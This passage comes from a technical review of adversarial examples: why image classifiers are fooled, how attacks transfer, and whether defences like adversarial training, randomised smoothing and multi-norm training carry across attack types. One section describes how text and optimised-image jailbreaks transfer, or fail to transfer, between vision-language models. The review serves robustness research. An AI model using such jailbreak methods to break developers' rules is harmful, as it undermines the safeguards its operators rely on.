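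Bugs are also fragile. The researchers made images that fooled one network but not its copies, then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training. The network went back to the original label for 85.7% of the images, compared with 4.5% for ordinary attacks. Distinguishing bugs from features this way assumes that separately trained copies learn nearly the same features. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for other causes, so these results limit their explanation without refuting it.

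A newer proposal is that the weakness comes from how networks store features. A network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, so the directions that stand for different concepts must overlap, and changing one disturbs others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows that this overlap is enough to create the weakness in synthetic settings where researchers controlled the overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy models and on ResNet18, a small image classifier, which suggest that superposition is at least one cause. Superposition could act together with brittle features, since the data would supply the patterns and the overlap would make them easier to disturb.

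### Concentration of measure

Some theorems suggest that the weakness has little to do with networks. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any region that holds a noticeable share of the probability. If a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong, nearly every other input may be close to one of those errors.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains this with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let $E$ be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and $E_\epsilon$ the set of all points within an L2 distance $\epsilon$ of it. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution with cumulative distribution function $\Phi$, then

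$$P(E_\epsilon) \geq \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(P(E)) + \epsilon\big).$$

Suppose each input consists of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers. For any classifier that errs on 1% of inputs, however it works, a change of length 4.65 is enough to reach an error from at least 99% of inputs, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33. A typical input has length 55, so the change is about 8% of its length. If each input has 150,528 numbers, a common size for photographs, a change of the same length is only 1.2% of the typical input's length.

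Real images do not follow a normal distribution. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves similar results for data on a sphere and in a cube, which is closer to the case of pixel values between 0 and 1. On the sphere, the probability that an input from a given class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within distance $\epsilon$ is at least

$$1 - \alpha\,\beta\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{n-1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\right),$$

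where $\alpha$ is the highest probability density of that class and $\beta$ is a constant that depends on the dimension $n$. The exponential term shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. For the cube, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) restates the condition: the probability approaches 1 if the highest density stays bounded. If the data instead crowd into a tiny part of the space, the density can grow fast enough to make the guarantee empty. On the cube, the guarantee is also empty in high dimensions for L-infinity changes, the kind that most image studies use.

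Photographs probably crowd together in this way, since almost all random combinations of pixels look like noise. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in an exponentially small volume. It also proves a partial converse, that a robust classifier exists if each class occupies its own small region and the regions are far enough apart, because the classifier can assign each region and a margin around it to one class. The paper cites human vision as a sign that natural images have this structure. However, its general proof doesn't show how to learn such a classifier.

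Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated how much of the problem on real data is due to concentration. They searched for a set of errors that would grow as little as possible when an attacker could change each image within a fixed budget. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, they found a set that covered 14.22% of images before the attack and 29.21% after it. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a similar error rate on unaltered images, but attacks raised it to 52.96%. Concentration could therefore account for only about half of the failures. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3, the error rates under attack were much closer, at 8.28% for the set and 10.70% for the network.

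The true minimum could be lower, because the search covered only sets of certain shapes. But even if a favourable set exists, training may not find the corresponding classifier. Progress since then suggests that much of the gap was avoidable. One newer CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 71.07%, so it misclassifies 28.93% of images under attacks within the same budget.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses similar geometry to these theorems to prove that convolutional networks with random weights also have adversarial examples. Because these networks have not been trained, brittle features in the data cannot explain their adversarial examples.

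### Class regions with too many dimensions

Salvatore and colleagues also blame high dimension, but of a different object. The number of pixels is fixed, and natural images vary in relatively few ways. What matters in their account is the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call its perceptual manifold:

$$\mathrm{PM} = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > p_0\}.$$

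Here $D$ is the number of input values, and the confidence threshold $p_0$ is 0.9. To sample from this set, they start with an image of random noise and change it step by step to make the class more probable, stopping once the network's confidence passes $p_0$.

They measure the dimension of a set of samples mainly by its participation ratio. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ be the variances of the samples along the principal directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). Then

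$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is exactly $k$. It is lower if a few directions dominate.

| Model | Input values | Dimension of the model's class regions | Dimension of natural images of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
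| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | more than 135,000 | about 20 |
| Standard ImageNet network (ResNet-50) | 150,528 | more than 130,000 | about 20 |

CLIP is trained to match images with text, so it has no fixed list of classes. The researchers instead collected images whose similarity to a description, such as "a photo of a bedroom", was at least 0.6. The images that matched a string of random letters formed a region with about as many dimensions as the regions for real descriptions, and samples from both looked like noise.

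The researchers propose a link to adversarial inputs: a region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every point. They illustrate this with a toy model that treats the class region as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the space of possible images. Its expected squared distance from a random image contains the term $(D-d)/6$, where $D$ is the number of input values, so this term falls steadily as $d$ rises. With 3,072 input values, the squared distance drops from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The expected squared distance between two random images is 512.

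In a comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the class regions of more robust networks tended to have fewer dimensions and lie further from a random image. Samples from the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks occasionally looked like a real horse, dog or deer. A smaller set of ImageNet models showed the same trend.

This correlation does not show that excess dimension causes the weakness. None of the networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its class regions, and adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness separately. The correlation is also loose, since a network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had class regions of 1,397 to 3,016 dimensions.

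Another complication is that the sampling method starts from noise, which varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions, and stops at the threshold. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change is enough and the sample remains almost pure noise, so its participation ratio must be near the maximum. The search has to change the noise more when the network is robust. Part of the correlation may therefore only reflect that some networks are easier to fool than others. The threshold is also stricter for robust networks, whose confidence on correctly classified test images is usually only 60% to 70%. The noise images do belong to the class regions, so the mismatch with human perception is real. But to test the causal claim, researchers would have to train networks to have lower-dimensional class regions without using attacks, and see whether robustness improves.

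### What the transfer of attacks shows

Attacks made for one network often work on another, which is some of the best evidence for a shared cause. If each network had its own random weaknesses, this would rarely happen. Networks even tend to give the same wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* found that when a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

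The near-linear explanation attributes the transfer of attacks between networks to similar weights, and the feature explanation attributes it to similar brittle patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested the feature explanation by training five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by attacks on the ResNet-50. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues provides some support for shared linear behaviour. Against the ResNet-50, the single-step attack was much weaker than the ten-step attack, but it transferred better, fooling a second convolutional network on 54.6% of images, compared with 36.5% for the ten-step attack. The extra steps probably exploit details that only the attacked network has.

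Evidence from transfer covers only models that take the same kind of input. Altered images that fool several image classifiers can't be tested on a malware scanner, so they don't show that scanners fail for the same reason. Even between models of the same kind, attacks do not always transfer.

In vision-language models, for example, text jailbreaks (written inputs that make a model break its developer's rules) often work on several models, but two research groups found that images optimised to do the same thing worked only on the models they were made for. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (later presented at ICLR 2026 as *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*). They distinguish attacks on the input, which all models share, from attacks on a model's internal representation, the numbers it computes from the input.

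Their simplest case has two models that always give the same output but represent the input differently. The first turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and computes $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second uses $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, so the two changes cancel out. Any change to $x$ has the same effect on both models. But if an attacker adds $\delta$ directly to the representation, the first model's output moves by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. When $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the best attack on the first model, the ratio of the two effects has an average size of about

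$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}},$$

where $H$ is the number of values in the representation. With 4,096 values this is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect has the wrong sign.

In the vision-language models studied, a projector translates the image into the numbers that the language model takes as input. Each model has its own projector, and the resulting representations differ greatly between models, so an adversarial image is in effect an attack on one model's internal representation. Text doesn't pass through the projector. When the researchers optimised text jailbreaks on two models at a time and tried them on 14 others, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100%.

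They also restored transfer by making the representations similar. They adapted one language model in several ways to get 13 closely related versions, and representation attacks transferred readily between them. Attacks on the image representation also transferred when the researchers optimised them against the language model alone, without the projector. These results support their account, but their mathematical model is much simpler than a real network, and the experiments cover only models with this kind of projector.

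The result limits what we can conclude from transfer, whether or not attacks transfer. Each of these models can be fooled by images made for it, so a failure to transfer doesn't mean that the weakness is absent or has a different cause. Mismatched projectors may hinder an attacker who must work from a different model, but they don't protect against one who has the target's weights.

### What each explanation predicts about defences

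If small effects add up because networks are nearly linear, training on random noise should help little, since the effects of noise mostly cancel out. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that networks trained on noisy digits still misclassified 86.2% to 90.4% of images altered by the single-step attack, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training. More strongly non-linear models should also resist attacks better, but the paper reports that they were hard to train.

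If the feature explanation is right, a defence should reduce clean accuracy somewhat, because it stops a network from using patterns that do help. Protection should also depend on the budget and the data, which determine which patterns are brittle. Crawford and colleagues found that adversarial training protected networks well against bugs, but that its protection against changes to real features failed once the budget reached about 32/255 on CIFAR-10. Another training method, which looks for weights that can vary slightly with little effect on the loss, protected specifically against bugs.

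Concentration of measure limits how robust any defence can make a network, although the limit may be high when the data occupy small, well-separated regions. In that case, a defence should exploit the structure of the particular data, which would make it harder to reuse elsewhere. The excess-dimension account makes the boldest prediction, which is that shrinking the class regions in every direction should increase robustness to attacks in general, including ones the designers did not anticipate.

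A shared cause does not mean that a defence will carry over. Adversarial training reduces a network's sensitivity to the changes it was trained on. In a linear model, training against L-infinity attacks amounts to penalising the sum of the absolute weights, since that sum determines how far such an attack can move the score. Training against L2 attacks penalises the length of the weight vector instead, and the two penalties can favour very different models.

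A linear model whose weight vector has length 1 can put all its weight on a single pixel value or spread it evenly over 3,072. An L-infinity attack of 8/255 can move the single-pixel model's score by 0.031 and the spread-out model's by 1.74, while an L2 attack of size 0.5 can move either score by 0.5. Switching from the spread-out model to the single-pixel one would therefore defend well against the L-infinity attack but not at all against the L2 attack, even though both attacks exploit the same linear sum.

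Deep networks are more complicated, but Ilyas and colleagues prove something similar for a simple problem with two normally distributed classes. Training against L2 attacks makes the classifier less sensitive in certain directions, even if those directions help it classify unaltered data. For some data, robustness to one type of change provably reduces robustness to another, and the same training can produce a different amount of robustness when the distribution of pixel values changes. The mismatch is greater between domains. A photograph classifier and a speech recogniser may both fail because many small effects add up, but making the classifier less sensitive to faint pixel patterns does not change how the recogniser responds to sound.

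## Does a defence against one attack stop another?

Even a linear model that resists L-infinity attacks may not resist L2 attacks. Image classification is the best field for checking whether the same is true of deep networks, because researchers there use the same datasets and limits on perturbation size and have tested many defences. However, many published image defences never stopped the attack they were designed for, so they had no protection to carry over to another.

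### Defences that never worked

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that had just appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued, without proof, that their methods withstood white-box attacks. The researchers attacked each defence within the limits its paper had set for an attacker. Seven defences relied on gradient masking, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

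Most attacks use the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each input number changed slightly. These attacks fail when a defence makes the gradient useless. Athalye and colleagues found three ways defences had done this, and a way around each.

Some defences include a step that has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The researchers kept the encoding when they computed the network's output, but used a smooth approximation of it when they computed the gradient. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the 50% that the defence's designers had reported to 0%, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). When the designers combined the encoding with adversarial training,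 they reported 80%, which the new attack reduced to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding achieved roughly 50%. The combined network did worse because it had learned to resist only the weak attack used in its training.

Other defences add randomness. One resizes and pads every image at random, so a gradient computed for one random choice misleads the attacker about the next. Averaging the gradient over many random choices reduced this defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. A third group, which includes the purifiers PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, uses a very long computation through which gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Replacing PixelDefend with a simple approximation when computing the gradient lowered its accuracy from 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN resisted better, with the attack succeeding on only 45% of handwritten digits.

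The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the researchers could not reduce either one's accuracy below the claimed figure. They measured 47% accuracy for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, close to the original 45.8%.

Gradient masking often leaves signs in a paper's own results. An attack that takes many steps should do better than one that takes a single step, and a white-box attack, which has full access to the model, should do better than one without it. A larger budget should help the attacker, and an unlimited budget should reduce accuracy to zero, because the attacker could swap in a different picture. Random guessing should not find adversarial inputs that a gradient attack has missed. The results for thermometer encoding broke the rule about access, because images made to fool a different network lowered its accuracy to 67%,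 while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

By 2020 nearly every paper on a new defence included adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether this had made evaluations reliable. They picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and, using existing techniques, substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, mostly to the level of an undefended model. The original papers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adjusting it to the new one.

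One of the thirteen defences masked gradients on purpose. It kept only the largest outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero, so even a tiny change to an image switched different units on and off and made the loss jump. To attack it, the researchers smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at each step. This reduced the robust accuracy of the defence, combined with adversarial training, from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

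Another defence was a detector based on the idea that adversarial images are less stable than ordinary ones under random noise. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each input until the network gave it almost the same scores as an ordinary image of another class, both with and without noise. The altered inputs always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of them, although it flagged some unaltered images.

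The researchers chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, and they accept that some of the ideas could still have merit if someone tested them properly. Even so, when one of these defences fails against a new kind of attack or on a new dataset, the failure is little evidence about transfer. It is only meaningful to ask whether protection carries over if the defence has survived adaptive attacks in its original setting. In image classification, the defences that have done so are mostly adversarial training and certified defences.

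### A task where no classifier resists both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that resistance to one attack can rule out resistance to another. Their proof concerns a simple artificial task. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, $x_0$, which usually equals the label, and $d$ weak features, each of which is only slightly related to it:

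$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of $\eta$ or $-\eta$, where $\eta$ is small. One of them alone is almost useless, but their sum can be very informative when $d$ is large.

Suppose an L-infinity attacker may change every feature by up to $2\eta$, and an L1 attacker may make changes totalling at most 2. By the theorem, no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, and a classifier could reach 50% by always answering +1.

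In the proof, the L-infinity attacker starts with an input labelled +1 and subtracts $2\eta$ from every weak feature, which gives these features exactly the distribution they have when the label is −1. The strong feature still looks like +1. The L1 attacker starts with an input labelled −1 and uses its whole budget to reverse the strong feature, so that it looks like +1 while the weak features still look like −1. The two altered inputs have the same distribution but different correct labels, so a classifier can't tell them apart.

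Let $a$ be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on these inputs, and $b$ the probability that it answers +1 in the mirror-image case, where the strong feature looks like −1 and the weak ones like +1. Then

$$\text{accuracy}_{\infty} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b), \qquad \text{accuracy}_{1} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + b - a),$$

and these add up to 1. Stronger attacks within the same budgets can only lower the sum.

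As an example, let $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta = 0.03$ and $p_0 = 0.95$, so that the L-infinity budget is 0.06.

| Classifier | No attack | L-infinity change of 0.06 | L1 change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Adds up the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so an L-infinity attacker, who can change each feature by at most 0.06, can't reverse its sign. An L1 attacker can change the features by a total of 2, which is enough to reverse it every time. The sum of the 10,000 weak features has a mean of 300 or −300 and a standard deviation of 100. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and without an attack its sign is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. An L1 attacker can move the sum by 2, which hardly changes that rate. An L-infinity attacker can move it by 10,000 × 0.06 = 600, which turns a mean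 of 300 into −300.

Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the attack. Ilyas and colleagues account for this by defining a feature as robustly useful only with respect to a given set of allowed changes. Combining the two classifiers does not get around the theorem, because it applies to every classifier, including any combination.

The trade-off between L-infinity and L1 robustness depends on how much each attacker may change, so the two are not incompatible in general. If the L-infinity attacker may change each feature by only 0.01, the sum of the weak features moves by 100 and keeps the correct sign about 97.7% of the time. The second classifier then resists both attacks well.

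Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L-infinity changes combined with small rotations and shifts, which they model as moving the strong feature to a different position among the weak ones. A classifier must either depend on the strong feature's position or use only the weak features. They acknowledge that real data are far more complicated than this task, but suggest that networks learn superficial patterns in real images that behave like the weak features.

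### Networks trained against a single attack

Tramèr and Boneh tested whether real networks show the same trade-off by training networks on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, L1 changes of up to about 7.8, or both. An L1 change of that size is enough to turn seven of an image's 3,072 brightness values from zero to full. The last column below gives the union accuracy, the share of images on which neither attack succeeds.

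| Trained against | No attack | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Whichever attack is worse for each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Some protection carried over, but much more in one direction than in the other. Training against L1 attacks raised accuracy under L-infinity attacks from zero to 53.4%, whereas training against L-infinity attacks raised accuracy under L1 attacks to only 16.4%. The trade-off is clearly less extreme for real images than in the artificial task, where raising one accuracy lowers the maximum possible value of the other.

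Training against both attacks gave the best union accuracy, but it was about five points below what a network could achieve without a trade-off. Such a network would match, on each attack, the best network trained specifically against it, and would reach a union accuracy of 66.2%. Across their experiments, Tramèr and Boneh usually found 5 to 10 points of extra error compared with networks trained against each attack separately.

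Protection carried over less well between L-infinity attacks and rotations and shifts. The network trained against L-infinity attacks classified 71.0% of images correctly under those attacks, but only 8.7% correctly both under those attacks and under rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. Training on rotations and shifts gave no protection against L-infinity attacks.

Training one network against several attacks failed most strikingly on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that many researchers had considered easy. Separate networks trained against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks had accuracies of 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% respectively under the attack each was trained against. A single network trained against all three had a union accuracy (the share of images it classified correctly under all three attacks) of only 52.4%, or 49.9% with a different way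 of combining the attacks.

Gradient masking was part of the reason the network trained against L-infinity attacks seemed to resist L2 attacks as well. Its accuracy under a standard L2 gradient attack was 78.1%, higher than the 74.7% of the network trained against L2 attacks. But when the researchers added attacks that use only the network's answers, its accuracy fell to 11.3%, close to the 8.5% of an undefended network.

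They traced this to the network's first layer, which had learned to ignore any brightness below 0.3, the same value as the L-infinity budget. Most pixels in these images are black, so an L-infinity attacker can't raise them above the threshold. An L2 attacker can, by concentrating the budget on a few pixels, but the gradient is zero until a pixel passes 0.3, so the attacker can't use it to choose which pixels to change. The networks trained against all three attacks learned the same threshold. A defence that worked against one attack had unintentionally produced false robustness to another by masking the gradient.

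Training against one attack can also lower accuracy against others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained networks on full-size photographs from 100 classes. They used five types of attack at several strengths, 32 combinations in all. One type, elastic deformation, bends an image slightly. Training against strong elastic deformations generally raised accuracy against them but lowered it against the other four types. Training against L2 attacks carried over better. Compared with training against L-infinity attacks, it gave slightly lower accuracy under L-infinity attacks and higher accuracy under everything else.

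Kang and colleagues also warn that the choice of attack budgets can create or hide such effects. If a tester compares a strong L1 attack with a weak L-infinity attack, a network may seem particularly vulnerable to L1 only because the L1 attack was stronger. They therefore tested each type of attack at a range of strengths, from barely harmful to strong enough to confuse people.

Average accuracy across attacks can also mislead. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports how accurate networks trained against one attack were when tested against twelve. The network trained against L2 attacks had an average accuracy of 46.03%, but its union accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under all twelve attacks, was only 0.51%. For the network trained against L-infinity attacks, the figures were 61.67% and 13.2%. Some of the twelve attacks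 were weak and raised the average without testing the defence much. Simulated snow, for example, lowered the first network's accuracy only from 90.04% to 89.3%. Union accuracy is more relevant to security because an attacker can choose whichever method works.

Later image defences have the same problem. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard under several norms. Their worst-case accuracy averaged 23.5 points lower than their accuracy under L-infinity attacks alone. L1 attacks consistently did the most damage to models trained against L-infinity attacks.

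### What a certificate covers

A certified defence avoids the problem of gradient masking, because its guarantee doesn't depend on any attack having failed. But it is still a guarantee about one kind of change. Randomised smoothing shows why. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier $g$ as the answer that an ordinary classifier $f$ gives most often when someone adds normally distributed noise to the input:

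$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x + z) = c\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most frequent answer under noise, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then no change with an L2 size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The radius grows with the amount of noise and with the majority for the leading answer.

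With two classes, the argument runs as follows. Adding a change $\delta$ to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Nothing is known about $f$ except that it gives the leading answer on a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, so one has to assume the worst. The worst $f$ turns out to be a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to $\delta$. For this classifier, the share of the moved cloud that still gets the leading answer is

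$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$. The formula gives a radius of 0.64. After a change of L2 size 0.5, at least 61% of the noisy copies still get the leading answer, so the answer stands. A change of size 0.7 could reduce that share to 45% and overturn the answer.

The noise is the same in every direction, so the calculation depends only on the length of $\delta$, and the certificate is for L2 changes. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius can't be improved without more information about $f$. Any longer change would flip the smoothed answer of some classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$. The certificate therefore doesn't cover larger changes, although the actual network may resist some of them.

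Every L2 certificate implies some protection in other norms, but that protection may be tiny. If a photograph has 150,528 values and a certified radius of 0.5, an attacker can change any single value by up to 127 brightness steps without breaking the guarantee. If the attacker changes all the values equally, the guarantee covers only about a third of a step each. Researchers usually test L-infinity attacks on such photographs with a budget of four steps. Changing every value by that much gives an L2 size of about 6.1, twelve times the certified radius.

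Certified accuracy also falls quickly as the radius grows. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correctly classified at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. More noise allows a larger radius but destroys more of the picture, so accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% for the classifier used at radius 0.5 to 44% for the one used at radius 3. The method also has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds, and each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

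*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that randomised smoothing can certify robustness in different norms if the noise distribution is changed. Laplace noise, for example, which produces large values more often than normal noise does, gives an L1 guarantee. A designer who wants protection in a different norm still has to choose new noise, retrain the classifier on it and compute new certificates.

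Some attacks fit none of these norms. Shifting a detailed photograph by one pixel may change thousands of brightness values, although a person would hardly notice. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. They also stress that a certificate concerns only whether the answer is stable, not whether it is correct. A classifier that always gave the same answer would earn a certificate for every input, and if an attacker has already moved an image far enough to change its label, the wrong label may be certified too. They argue that current certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. That seems too harsh when a designer knows that attackers will stay within the certified norm and radius, but designers rarely know this outside the laboratory.

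### Training against several attacks at once

The obvious reply to all this is to train against more than one attack. The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues already allows for it, since the set of allowed changes can be the union of an L1, an L2 and an L-infinity set:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{p \in \{1,2,\infty\}}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon_p} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

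At each training step, the trainer makes three altered versions of every image, one for each type of attack, and uses the one with the highest loss. Averaging the three losses instead usually gives better clean accuracy but lower union accuracy, because good results against two attacks can offset a bad result against the third. Generating all three versions is slow, so some methods pick one attack type at random each time.

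In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) compared these methods on CIFAR-10, using a small 18-layer network and perturbation limits of 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity.

| Training method | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all three attacks | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Random choice of L1 or L-infinity | 82.2% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 42.4% |
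| Worst of all three attacks | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

RAMP is a training method meant to keep a network robust to one attack while it learns to resist another. When a network trained against L-infinity attacks then trains on L1 attacks for a single pass through the data, it loses much of its earlier robustness. RAMP therefore selects images on which the network still resists the L-infinity attack, and pushes its output on the L1 version of each towards its output on the L-infinity version. It also adds part of the weight changes that ordinary training would make, to protect clean accuracy. RAMP gained only 0.6 points over training on the worst attack, about as much as results varied between repeated runs.

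At these budgets, defending against all three norms instead of L-infinity alone involves a modest trade-off on real images. An 18-layer network that Jiang and Singh trained only against L-infinity attacks had 47.4% accuracy under those attacks and 84.2% on unaltered images. RAMP, which covers all three norms, was 1.4 points worse under L-infinity attacks and 3.0 points worse on unaltered images.

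Protection does carry over in one case in the table. The second method never trains on L2 attacks, yet its accuracy under them was within a percentage point of the best. This is because, with these budgets, nearly every allowed L2 change is a mixture of an allowed L1 change and an allowed L-infinity change. Tramèr and Boneh prove that a linear classifier that resists two such sets of changes also resists mixtures of them, and networks seem close enough to linear around a given image for this to hold approximately.

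This help disappears when the L2 budget grows. Jiang and Singh raised it from 0.5 to 1.5 and left the other two budgets unchanged. The method that never trained on L2 attacks had a union accuracy of 25.5%, while RAMP, which could switch to the attacks that now mattered most, reached 37.1%. A defence that covers one set of budgets may not cover another, even among these three norms.

Larger networks and more training data help considerably. RAMP reached a union accuracy of 53.3% on CIFAR-10, and 90.6% accuracy on unaltered images, when it started from a large network that already resisted L-infinity attacks. Its best union accuracy on ImageNet was 29.1%.

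Work in 2026 has brought small further gains. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to RAMP's training, and reports a higher union accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses several sets of weights to resist different attacks, rather than one set for all of them. It trains one network against L1 attacks and another against L-infinity attacks, then finds a curve of intermediate weights between them along which the networks still work well. Networks near each end resist that end's attack best, while those in between do better against L2. The method takes parts of several of these networks as "experts" and trains a router to send each input to one of them.

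An attacker can also target the router, since a change that sends an image to the wrong expert may be enough to fool the system. Zhang and Wang therefore leave out any expert that is too weak against the other attacks. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, their method's union accuracy was 2.37 points higher than that of the best earlier method they tested. On a 100-class selection from ImageNet, it was 2.13 points higher. Robust accuracy on harder datasets is often low even against attacks in a single norm. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists networks with robust accuracy between 16% and 54% on CIFAR-100 under L-infinity attacks alone.

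### Attacks that were not in the training set

Training on three norms also helps somewhat against other attacks. Jiang and Singh tested networks of the same design on six attacks that none of them had trained on, including simulated fog and snow, elastic deformation and changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression uses. The network trained against L-infinity attacks alone classified 19.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under all six. Training on the worst of the three norms raised this to 24.4%, and RAMP raised it to 26.1%. RAMP's accuracy under the JPEG attack was 56.1%, compared with 33.4% for L-infinity training, but its accuracy under fog was slightly lower than that of L-infinity training.

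An attacker can also combine attacks that a network has trained on separately. Tramèr and Boneh tested their CIFAR-10 network trained against both L-infinity changes and rotations by letting the attacker use part of each budget on the same image. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, and in the same test on MNIST it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixtures of L-infinity and L1 changes had much less effect, as the argument about linear classifiers would suggest, lowering CIFAR-10 accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

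When more such attacks are added to the training set, they interfere with one another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured this for 21 attacks by briefly training a network on each and recording how its accuracy under the others changed. Training on L1, L2 or L-infinity attacks improved robustness to most of the attacks that imitate natural changes to a picture, but training on most of the natural-change attacks tended to reduce robustness to the other three. The losses summed over all pairs of attacks were larger than the gains.

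## Does a defence survive a change of data?

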